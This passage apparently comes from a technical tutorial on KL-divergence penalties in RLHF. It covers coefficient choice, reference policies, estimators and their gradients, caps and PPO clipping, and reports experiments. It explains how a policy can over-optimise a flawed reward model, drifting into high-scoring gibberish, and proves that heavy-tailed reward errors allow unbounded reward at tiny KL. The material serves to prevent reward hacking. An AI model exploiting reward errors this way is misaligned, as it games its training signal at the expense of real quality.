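The last two rows come from Lambert, who describes a move from adjustable coefficients to small fixed ones and, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, to no penalty. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0 for the final version.

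Copying a coefficient from another recipe is risky because its effect depends on the scale of the reward and on how the code computes the penalty. With Ziegler and colleagues' normalised scores, β = 0.1 subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of reward for each nat of KL. GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty per nat, measured in raw reward, is β times that standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses pass and about 0.1 when one in a hundred does. With the same β, the penalty per nat in raw reward is therefore about five times smaller on the harder prompt.

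Searching over a few coefficients is safer. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 with PPO. Steps of about a factor of three cover a wide range in few runs. One can then pick the coefficient whose model has the best independent score and check that model's fluency separately.

β also has a direct interpretation on the reward–KL frontier, where it equals the slope, the reward gained from one more nat. In the example, going from β = 0.67 to β = 0.5 adds 0.26 nats and 0.147 points, or 0.57 points per nat, which lies between the two coefficients. Choosing β thus means deciding at what rate extra reward-model score stops being worth the extra drift.

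### Aiming for a distance instead of fixing a price

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates, and raising it tenfold takes about 116. This makes the controller stable but slow, and a policy that drifts suddenly can move far from the reference before β rises enough to restrain it. A sensible initial β therefore still matters, especially in a short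 run.

The same idea can take the form of a constrained problem, which is to maximise the reward subject to KL ≤ κ. The standard method treats β as a Lagrange multiplier and updates it alongside the policy:

β ← max(0, β + η · (KL − κ))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls, if necessary to zero, while it is under. With κ = 0.5 nats, the multiplier in the three-response example settles at 0.5. Lambert notes that PPO's original paper already included a version that doubled or halved β around a target. Later work on constrained reinforcement learning used full PID controllers, which react to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

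A KL limit is easier to compare across runs than a penalty coefficient, but choosing it requires the same knowledge. The policy's KL will usually rise to the limit, since more KL permits a higher reward-model score. In the example, the independent judge's score peaks near 0.2 nats, so a controller with a target of 0.5 nats would steadily push the policy past the peak. An average KL can also hide large movements on a few prompts. If the policy moves 100 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, the average is 1 nat.

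### Signs of a bad coefficient

When β is far too high, the KL stays close to zero, the reward-model score hardly rises, and the samples read like the reference policy's. A learning rate that is too low produces much the same symptoms. To tell the two apart, one can repeat the start of the run with β reduced to a tenth of its value. If the KL and the score both rise, β was too high.

When β is too low, KL and the reward-model score keep rising while the independent score levels off or falls. Entropy and the share of distinct word pairs often fall at the same time. Lambert adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. But the shape of the KL curve alone isn't enough to tell whether β is too low. He shows a public GRPO run of OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 that he considers healthy. Its verifiable reward rose over about a million episodes, while its KL rose and then fluctuated.

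Another check is to compare the total penalty, β times the KL, with the gain in reward. The reference policy has zero penalty, so another policy improves on it under the training objective only if the gain is larger than the penalty. In the example at β = 0.5, the gain is 0.475 points and the penalty is 0.25. If the penalty is larger than the gain, the policy is doing worse on the objective than the model it started from, probably because of an error in the code or drift that doesn't increase reward.

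### Choosing the reference policy

When the reference is the supervised fine-tuned model that training starts from, the KL begins at zero, and the reward model has usually been trained on text similar to the reference's output. Because π* reweights the reference probabilities by reward, it keeps the reference's habits wherever they don't affect the reward. Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books for their style tasks, so that staying near the reference meant continuing a story coherently.

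Their reference also had a reduced sampling temperature, 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries and 0.5 for news summaries. A lower temperature shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones, so it changes the reference policy even though the network stays the same. If we treat each response in the example as a single token, a temperature of 0.7 cuts C's reference probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14,500. C then overtakes A at β = 0.22 instead of 0.31. The drawback is less variety, since B's share also falls, from 40% to 36%.

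### Updating the reference during training

A fixed reference becomes more restrictive during training because any further improvement has to start from a policy that has already moved away from it. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested updating the reference during training. They used DPO and two related methods, which train on fixed preference pairs and include the policy-to-reference probability ratio in the loss. Their soft update mixes the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step, with weight α. Their hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps.

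The results depended heavily on how fast the reference moved. GPT-4 compared the summaries of Reddit posts that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote after DPO training with a moving reference to those it wrote after training with a fixed one.

| Update | Moving reference preferred | Fixed reference preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, every 512 steps | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Hard, every 64 steps | 30.4% | 59.6% |
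| Soft, α = 0.6 | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 19.0% | 75.4% |

Even at good settings, the gains here were modest and did not hold for every model. With α = 0.6, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did worse than ordinary DPO on both summaries and dialogue. The gains were larger for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. A hard update every 32 steps raised the length-corrected win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% when training started from the base model, but only from 40.3% to 42.8% when it started from the instruction-tuned model. Updating every 32 steps helped Llama 3, while updating every 64 steps was harmful for the Pythia summaries, so these settings do not transfer from one task to another.

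Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL from the original supervised model. Fixed and moving references gave similar quality at low KL, but quality began to decline at a lower KL with the fixed reference. Their quality score averages GPT-4's ratings of coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness on 150 provocative prompts, so it doesn't measure fluency separately. The experiments also did not include PPO or GRPO, in which the policy trains on its own new text and has more opportunity to find errors in a reward model.

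A moving reference removes the limit on total drift. Suppose that training reaches the optimum for β, then copies that policy into the reference and starts again with the same reward. The second round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) once more. After n rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(n·r/β), where π_ref is the original reference, so n rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/n. In the three-response example, β = 1 looks safe in any single round:

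| Round | Share of C | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.40 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.40 | 5.36 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.11 | 6.61 |

The KL from each round's starting policy never exceeds about 0.4 nats, and it is smaller in the fifth round than in the fourth, yet after five rounds almost every response is gibberish. A run with a moving reference should therefore also log the KL from the original reference, which requires saving that model and running it at least occasionally.

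If the reward comes from a reward model, that model can be updated along with the reference. Ziegler and colleagues kept the reference fixed, but in their online runs they retrained the reward model 19 times as they collected human comparisons of the current policy's text. For summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy about two-thirds of the time over one trained on comparisons of the initial model's text. For the style tasks, online collection made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues found the online system hard to debug and its data quality hard to control, and they recommended collecting comparisons in large batches between training runs instead.

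### When a small KL still allows a huge reward

All of these choices rely on the assumption that a small KL limits the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Formally, for every a > 0, the probability that the reward exceeds t, multiplied by e^(at), grows without limit as t increases.

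The theorem assumes that the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, and that it depends only on the finished text. It also assumes that each chosen token is appended to the text, as in a language model. Under these conditions, for any reward M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL from the reference below ε. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for a constant c. These responses score at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. As t grows, fewer responses need to change, and because the tail is heavy, responses above t are common enough under the reference that the change adds little KL.

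For example, we can set c = 10 and compare a power-law tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the power law, the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points becomes almost zero, whereas with the exponential tail it is about 10 nats at either threshold. The formula for the optimum also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because Z(x) is infinite at every β.

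If the heavy tail comes from errors while true quality is light-tailed, such policies can earn unlimited reward and be no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. But it shows only that these policies exist. Training might never find them, because a policy that produces the extreme responses once in 100,000 samples gives an algorithm very little to reinforce.

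The opposite result is more encouraging but requires stronger assumptions. If error and true quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true quality of the optimum without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error, so selecting for very high reward yields middling responses.

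Kwa and colleagues checked whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, produced heavy-tailed scores. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal and the larger model's were ambiguous. On text written by a Llama chat model, a more realistic reference policy, the larger model's scores looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They did not search every sequence, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

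Over-optimisation occurs in practice anyway, so heavy tails are probably not its usual cause. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on quality, as in the three-response example, where the worst response has the largest error. A developer worried about heavy tails can bound the reward, for example with a sigmoid or by clipping. This removes the catastrophic case but can introduce other errors if extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading agent's profits.

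### Alternatives to reverse KL

Reverse KL is an f-divergence. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to each response's reference ratio u = π_θ/π_ref and averages the result over the reference policy. Reverse KL uses u · log u, forward KL uses −log u, and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses (u − 1)². When C becomes 100 times as probable as under the reference, u · log u is 461, (u − 1)² is 9,801, and −log u is −4.6. χ² therefore penalizes rare text that has become common much more heavily than reverse KL does, and forward KL does not penalize it directly.

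The main argument for χ² is that it limits reward error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the average error under the current policy by √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. In the example, the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.158. The policy that produces 10% gibberish has a χ² of 9.8, so its average error can be at most 0.52, and the actual value is 0.50. The bound holds whenever the average squared error is finite, which is true of many heavy-tailed distributions. For the power-law policies above, χ² is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, even as their KL approaches zero.

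*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL and order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher orders kept the proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did. The experiments created these conditions deliberately, so they do not show that ordinary reward models need the stronger penalty.

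Coefficients for different divergences are not comparable, so a fair comparison requires equal reward-model scores. The following policies are optimal for three divergences in the three-response example, with β chosen for each to give a score of 1.078.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 96.1% | 0% | 3.9% | 0.883 |
| Reverse KL | 84.7% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 0.693 |
| Forward KL | 57.7% | 25.6% | 16.7% | 0.243 |

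χ² halves the share of gibberish compared with reverse KL, but it also eliminates B. Under χ² the optimal ratio u rises in a straight line with the reward, so it reaches zero for responses that score low enough. Under reverse KL every response keeps some probability. Forward KL preserves the most variety and gives the worst protection against the exploit. χ² doesn't forbid C either, since at a low enough β the gibberish takes over again.

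Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and variety when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a version of DPO that accepts different divergences. Reverse KL gave the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2%, and the lowest share of distinct word pairs, 15.1%. Forward KL gave 54.3% and 21.0%. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between the two, was nearly as accurate as reverse KL, at 66.8%, and slightly more varied, at 15.9%. Wang and colleagues did not test χ², because their derivation excludes divergences that allow probabilities of zero.

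Other divergences are also harder to use in PPO. When Wang and colleagues subtracted forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties from the reward, the penalties fluctuated so much that the value model could not learn to predict accurately, and training became unstable. Moving the penalty into the loss helped. χ² is likely to be even harder to use, because squaring the ratio lets a few rare samples dominate the estimate. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), a theoretical study of the wider family, notes that most practical implementations still use reverse KL.

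## Computing the penalty from sampled text: estimators, placement and caps

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, which is easy to compute in the running example because there are only three. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a real policy has 10^2,500 possible responses of 500 tokens, so training code estimates the divergence from responses the policy has just generated. Implementers have to choose a formula for the estimate and decide whether to put it in the reward or the loss. Some plausible combinations have no effect on drift, and others make training collapse.

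A partial solution is to sample the response but sum exactly over the vocabulary at each position. This removes some of the noise, but for one 500-token response it needs 100 million probabilities from the two policies. Most code uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### Three estimators

For a sampled response or token, let u = π_ref/π_θ, the inverse of the reference ratio. John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, compared three estimators in a 2020 blog post, and their names have stuck:

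- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the reference log-ratio, so its average over the current policy's text is the reverse KL by definition. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This extra term averages zero because π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ) sums to 1 over all responses, so k3 has the same average as k1, but k3 is never negative. The average of k2 is close to the reverse KL only when the two policies are close.

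The table shows all three for the optimal policy at β = 0.5 in the three-response example.

| Response | Current probability | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 84.7% | 0.709 | 0.344 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| B (dull) | 7.6% | 5.236 | −1.656 | 1.370 | 2.580 |
| C (gibberish) | 7.7% | 0.013 | 4.344 | 9.437 | 3.357 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

k2 overestimates the KL by about 76% here. k3 became popular because it is usually less noisy than k1. For the optimal policy at β = 1, which is closer to the reference, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 0.17 for k3 and 0.45 for k1. At β = 0.5, the standard deviations are 1.06 and 1.23, so k3 loses most of its advantage.

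k3 can also be much noisier than k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, estimated the divergence of a narrow bell curve from a wide one, using 10,000 samples each time. The true value was 1.13. In four trials k1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98, with a standard deviation that varied from 1.5 to 27.

A policy that has lost its variety is narrow in the same way. Suppose it answers A in all but about one case in a million, and its KL from the reference is 0.51 nats. On a sample of A, k1 gives 0.51 but k3 gives only 0.11. The remaining 0.40 of k3's average comes from enormous values on responses that a batch will almost never contain. A log based on k3 can therefore understate a collapse, so k1 is safer for monitoring.

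### From values to gradients

Liu and colleagues' main argument is that training depends on the gradient of the penalty, and that an accurate estimate of the penalty's value can have a useless gradient.

When the penalty is in the reward, the algorithm treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇ log π_θ(y), the change in parameters that makes response y more likely. When the penalty is in the loss, the algorithm differentiates the penalty formula. Both methods give an average over samples of c(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y), and only the coefficient c(y) differs. Minimising the penalty makes responses with above-average coefficients less likely.

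The correct coefficient follows from differentiating the reverse KL:

∇KL = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) · (log [π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) = E[(k1 + 1) · ∇ log π_θ(y)]

The 1 adds nothing in expectation, because E[∇ log π_θ(y)] is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The correct coefficient is therefore k1, and the common options compare with it as follows.

- **k1 in the reward** has the coefficient k1, which is correct.
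- **k1 as a loss** has the coefficient 1 for every response. The reference term disappears on differentiation, and the expected gradient is zero.
- **k2 as a loss** has the coefficient k1, because the derivative of half a square is the quantity itself. It gives the right gradient despite being wrong as a value.
- **k3 as a loss**, the standard choice in GRPO, has the coefficient 1 − u.
- **k3 in the reward** has the coefficient k3.

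We can see what these coefficients do by computing how one step on the penalty alone would change each response's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the policy in the table above. The change is proportional to the response's probability multiplied by the amount by which the average coefficient exceeds the response's own.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | +0.132 | +0.164 | −0.296 |
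| k1 as a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 as a loss | −0.247 | +0.323 | −0.076 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.379 | −0.159 | −0.220 |

With k3 as a loss, the gibberish C is pushed down only about a quarter as hard as it should be, because its coefficient is 0.99 instead of 4.34. The coefficient is 1 − u, which never exceeds 1 however far a response's probability has risen above the reference. When a response's probability has fallen below the reference, the coefficient is too large in magnitude. B gets −4.24 instead of −1.66, and a response that had fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability would get −999 on the rare occasions when the policy sampled it.

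The logit changes for k3 as a loss are exactly π_ref − π_θ, which is the gradient step for the forward KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah et al., 2025) shows that in a real language model this holds token by token on text sampled from the current policy. GRPO's penalty therefore has the value of a reverse KL but trains the model like a forward KL. In the earlier comparison of divergences, the forward KL gave weaker protection against the exploit.

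k3 in the reward has a worse fault. Because k3 is positive whether a response has risen or fallen, it penalises B for having become rarer, which makes B rarer still and increases the charge. Its gradient equals that of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL, so training is partly rewarded for abandoning text that the reference often writes. Putting k3 in both places cancels the error, since its two coefficients add up to k1 (for C, 3.357 + 0.987 = 4.344).

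Liu and colleagues also discuss an alternative, the penalty used for the MiniMax-01 model. Its coefficient, π_θ − π_ref, always lies between −1 and 1, which prevents extreme updates. But the coefficient for C would be only 0.076, so this penalty barely restrains a rare response that has become a hundred times more common.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The proof that using k2 as a loss matches using k1 in the reward treats a whole response as one action. Code that applies k2 separately to each token omits part of the gradient, because an early token also affects the divergence at later tokens.

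In the two-token version of the example, the policy that produces 10% gibberish has a log-ratio of 0.152 on the first token, which A and C share. After that token, the expected divergence at the second position is another 0.505 nats. With k1 in the reward, the correction to the first token reflects both amounts, 0.657 nats on average, while with k2 applied per token it reflects only the 0.152. The second token, where the text goes wrong, gets the full correction either way. The difference matters most when an ordinary-looking opening leads to text far from the reference.

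### When the samples come from the old policy

All of these results assume that the current policy generated the text. This is no longer true after the first gradient step on a batch, so the code has to multiply each coefficient by the update ratio. For the second token of C in the earlier example, that ratio is 1.14, and without the correction the token's weight in the penalty is about an eighth too low.

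PPO applies this correction automatically to a penalty in the reward, because it multiplies the whole advantage by the update ratio (within its clipping limits). For a penalty in the loss, the correction has to be added separately, and Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly leave it out.

The omission makes k1 harmful as a loss. Once the policy has moved, the average of ∇ log π_θ over text sampled from the old policy is no longer zero. Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the text in the batch, which increases the divergence from the old policy.

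Liu and colleagues recommend turning the loss into its equivalent coefficient, recomputing that coefficient at each pass over the batch, and either merging it with the reward or giving it a separate clipped term. Merging is simpler and avoids a sign error in their formula for the separate term. PPO's objective takes the smaller of a clipped and an unclipped term, so the penalty has to be negative before the two are compared, but their formula compares first and subtracts afterwards. Implemented as written, it would stop lowering the probability of a token once that probability had risen past the clipping margin.

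Another correction also repairs k3. Shah and colleagues attribute it to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Liu and others. The code multiplies k3 by the update ratio and differentiates the product. The derivative of the ratio contributes k3 and the derivative of k3 contributes 1 − u, which together make k1:

∇(ratio · k3) = ratio · (k3 + 1 − u) · ∇ log π_θ = ratio · k1 · ∇ log π_θ

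This gives the right gradient for the divergence at each token, but only an approximate one for whole responses, because a per-token ratio leaves out the change in the preceding text's probability.

### Experiments on estimators and placement

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems. They generated eight responses per prompt and took one gradient step per batch, so the responses always came from the current policy. They report a coefficient of β = 0.5 for the smaller model. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks.

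| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the derivation predicts, using k1 as a loss gave much the same results as using no penalty. In the 7B run, the policy trained with k1 ended further from the reference than the unpenalised one, after a sudden jump late in training. At the same coefficient, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made training steadier, but scores were slightly lower.

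With either working penalty, the 7B model scored at least 10 points lower in mathematics and more than 28 points lower on the general benchmarks than without a penalty. The unpenalised model also improved most on the general benchmarks, so this experiment gives no sign that the penalty protected earlier abilities, although the very low starting scores suggest that some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the expected format. The β of 0.5 is also ten times the value in open-instruct. Because k2 and k3 ended at different distances from the reference, comparing them at equal β cannot show which has the better reward–KL frontier.

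Shah and colleagues tested weaker penalties, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with five responses per prompt.

k1 as a loss made training unstable for Llama at every coefficient except 0.1, and for Qwen at some of the larger ones. When the researchers took four gradient steps per batch, the Qwen runs collapsed at every coefficient, which fits the argument about old text above. k3 in the reward led to complete or partial collapse in both models at every coefficient. k3 as a loss and k1 in the reward were both stable, and for both a larger coefficient meant lower accuracy.

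Of the two stable options, putting k1 in the reward gave better models than using k3 as a loss. Its relative advantage at β = 0.05 was as follows.

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In a shorter experiment with Qwen at β = 0.1, the researchers also put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which in theory gives the correct gradient. Both versions did better than k3 in the loss alone. k3 in both places scored highest on the science questions, and k1 in the reward alone scored highest on mathematics. Since k3 did well once its gradient was correct, an incorrect gradient is a more likely cause of the earlier difference than estimator noise.

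These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that k3 as a loss scored slightly higher than k2 as a loss. The k2 loss should have the same gradient as k1 in the reward. The conflict may come from the much larger coefficient, because at β = 0.5 a weaker pull toward the reference policy may have done less damage. The code may also apply k2 token by token, in which case the two gradients would not match.

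Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which text generation and gradient steps run in parallel and the text can come from a version of the model many updates old. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, although neither has an exact gradient in this setting. The other two configurations were again unstable. Stability is therefore a reason to keep a small penalty even with verifiable rewards, where there is no reward model to over-optimise.

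Both studies measured whether answers were correct, but neither had anyone judge fluency or variety. In the Qwen runs, Shah and colleagues found that using k3 as a loss kept the forward KL lower, as expected from its gradient, and that using k1 in the reward led to lower entropy. The more accurate models may therefore be less varied. The researchers say these measurements do not explain the difference in accuracy.

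### Capping the log-ratio

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate an estimate of the KL. One remedy is to cap the log-ratio, replacing any value above τ with τ and any below −τ with −τ. Kenton Tang, Yuzhu Chen and Fengxiang He analyse this method in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

They ask how accurately one can estimate a policy's penalised reward from n prompts with K responses each, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the cap, each response contributes a value from an interval of length 1 + 2βτ. Standard bounds for averages then give a sampling error of at most (1 + 2βτ) · α with probability 1 − δ, where

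α = √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)

A lower cap therefore reduces the sampling error, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. The resulting mismatch is at most β times the average amount by which absolute log-ratios exceed τ, and sampling more responses does not reduce it. For the optimal policy at β = 0.5, a cap of 3 nats lowers the measured KL from 0.50 to 0.40.

Tang and colleagues choose the cap τ to minimise the sum of the two errors. Raising τ increases the first error at a rate of 2βα and reduces the second at a rate of β times the share of responses beyond the cap. The sum is smallest when these rates are equal, so β cancels out and the best cap affects a share 2α of responses. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, that share is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. With fewer than 20 prompts, the rule sets the cap to zero, which removes the KL term.

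The rule is designed for evaluating a given policy and can be dangerous when used to set the penalty in training. In the example, a share of 14% puts the cap at 1.66 nats. Only response C, the gibberish that the penalty is meant to restrain, is above that cap.

C's log-ratio reaches 3 nats when its probability reaches 2%, and it would reach 6.9 if the policy produced only C. With a cap of 3, the penalty on each C response stops growing once C's probability reaches 2%. If the capped term is part of a differentiated loss, its gradient is zero beyond the cap, so it does not lower C's probability at all.

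If the capped k1 is in the reward, a response above the cap still receives a constant penalty of βτ, but this may not be enough to restrain it. At β = 0.5 and τ = 3, C's reward after the penalty is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, however common C becomes. Training settles when the other responses also have a reward of 1.5 after the penalty. A then has a log-ratio of −1 and a probability of 22%, B has at most 2%, and C has at least 76%. Without the cap, C would have 7.7%.

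A cap of 5 nats would leave the optimum unchanged, because C's log-ratio there is only 4.34. A cap is therefore safest well above any log-ratio the developer would accept, so that it removes only extreme outliers. The right level also depends on whether the cap applies per token or per response. An ordinary 500-token answer that drifts by 0.01 nats per token has a total log-ratio of 5 nats, so a 3-nat cap would affect it if applied per response but not if applied per token. Logging the share of capped samples makes it easy to notice when the cap starts to weaken the penalty.

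### Weighting the penalty by token

A cap reduces the penalty where the policy has moved furthest. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, reduce it where the reference policy is unsure what to write. They multiply each token's log-ratio by a power of the reference's certainty, defined as

certainty = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the reference policy's next-token distribution and H_max is the largest entropy possible with that vocabulary. The certainty is 1 when the reference allows only one token and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely.

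In one experiment, a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters learned to add numbers step by step and was then trained with reinforcement learning to handle longer numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Most failures came from a few critical tokens, where the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. Before reinforcement learning, the model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, by an average of 0.33 if it had learned three-digit addition and 0.13 if it had learned seven-digit addition.

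Extending a seven-digit model to eight digits gave clearly higher accuracy with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, whereas it often fell back to its initial level under the standard one. The gain held over a wide range of exponents.

In the three-response example, the weighting would work well. If only two tokens are possible at each position, the reference's certainty is 0.03 at the first, where its probability is split between the openings of good and dull answers, and 0.98 at the second, where C turns into gibberish. With an exponent of 1, the penalty for C falls only from 4.61 to 4.38 nats, while the choice of opening carries almost no penalty.

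It is less clear that the method suits ordinary RLHF. In open-ended writing many continuations are acceptable, so the reference is often uncertain and the penalty would often be weak. Where the reference is confidently wrong, the penalty stays at full strength and discourages the policy from correcting the mistake, a limitation that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. The exponent's effect also depends on vocabulary size. When the reference is split evenly between two tokens, the certainty is 0.75 with a vocabulary of 16 characters but 0.94 with one of 50,000 tokens. An exponent of 10 would cut the penalty to 6% of its full size with the smaller vocabulary, but only to 52% with the larger one. The study measured correct sums, so its results don't show how the method affects fluency or how it works with learned rewards.

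### Common faults and their symptoms

Many of these mistakes raise no error message. One test is to start from a checkpoint that has already drifted from the reference, set the task reward to zero and train briefly. A working penalty should steadily reduce the KL. At the first step of a normal run, when the current and reference policies are identical, every estimator should give zero.

| Fault | Likely symptom |
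|---|---|
| k1 as a differentiated loss | Changing β hardly affects the KL; large values of β make training erratic |
| k3 in the reward | Accuracy collapses, even at small β |
| Wrong sign on the penalty | The KL grows faster when β is raised |
| No update-ratio correction for a penalty in the loss | The same β restrains the policy differently with one gradient step per batch than with several |
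| k2 logged as the KL | The logged value is well above the average of k1 on the same samples |
| k3 as the only logged KL | Low readings with occasional huge spikes while entropy falls |
| Different temperature or token alignment for the two policies | The KL is not zero at the first step |
| Prompt or padding tokens included in the sum | The KL per response changes with prompt length or batch padding |
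| Cap set too low | The penalty levels off while the uncapped KL keeps rising |

Settings with similar names can select different methods, so the code is worth checking as well as the configuration. For example, Shah and colleagues put the k1 estimator in the reward in the training library verl by setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, they do this by choosing the k1 estimator and leaving the separate KL-loss option off.

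## Clipping each update: what it limits and what it lets through

PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which restrains movement from the old policy (the one that generated the current batch of text) instead of the reference policy. Some limit of this kind is useful because the algorithms take several gradient steps on the same text, which becomes a worse guide for updates as the policy moves away from the old one.

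### The clipped objective

For a sampled token, let w be the update ratio π_θ/π_old and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average over sampled tokens of

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ε is a small margin, often 0.2. Inside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 the two terms are equal and the objective is simply w · A. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage and on which end of the interval the ratio has passed.

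| Advantage | Update ratio | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 (inside) | 1.1 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.3 (above) | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 (below) | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.9 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 (below) | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 (above) | −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |

Clipping is therefore one-sided. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and later steps can correct it. That correction may be weak, because the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability is w · A, the ratio times the advantage. If the ratio for a token with positive advantage has fallen to 0.1, the gradient is a tenth of its original strength.

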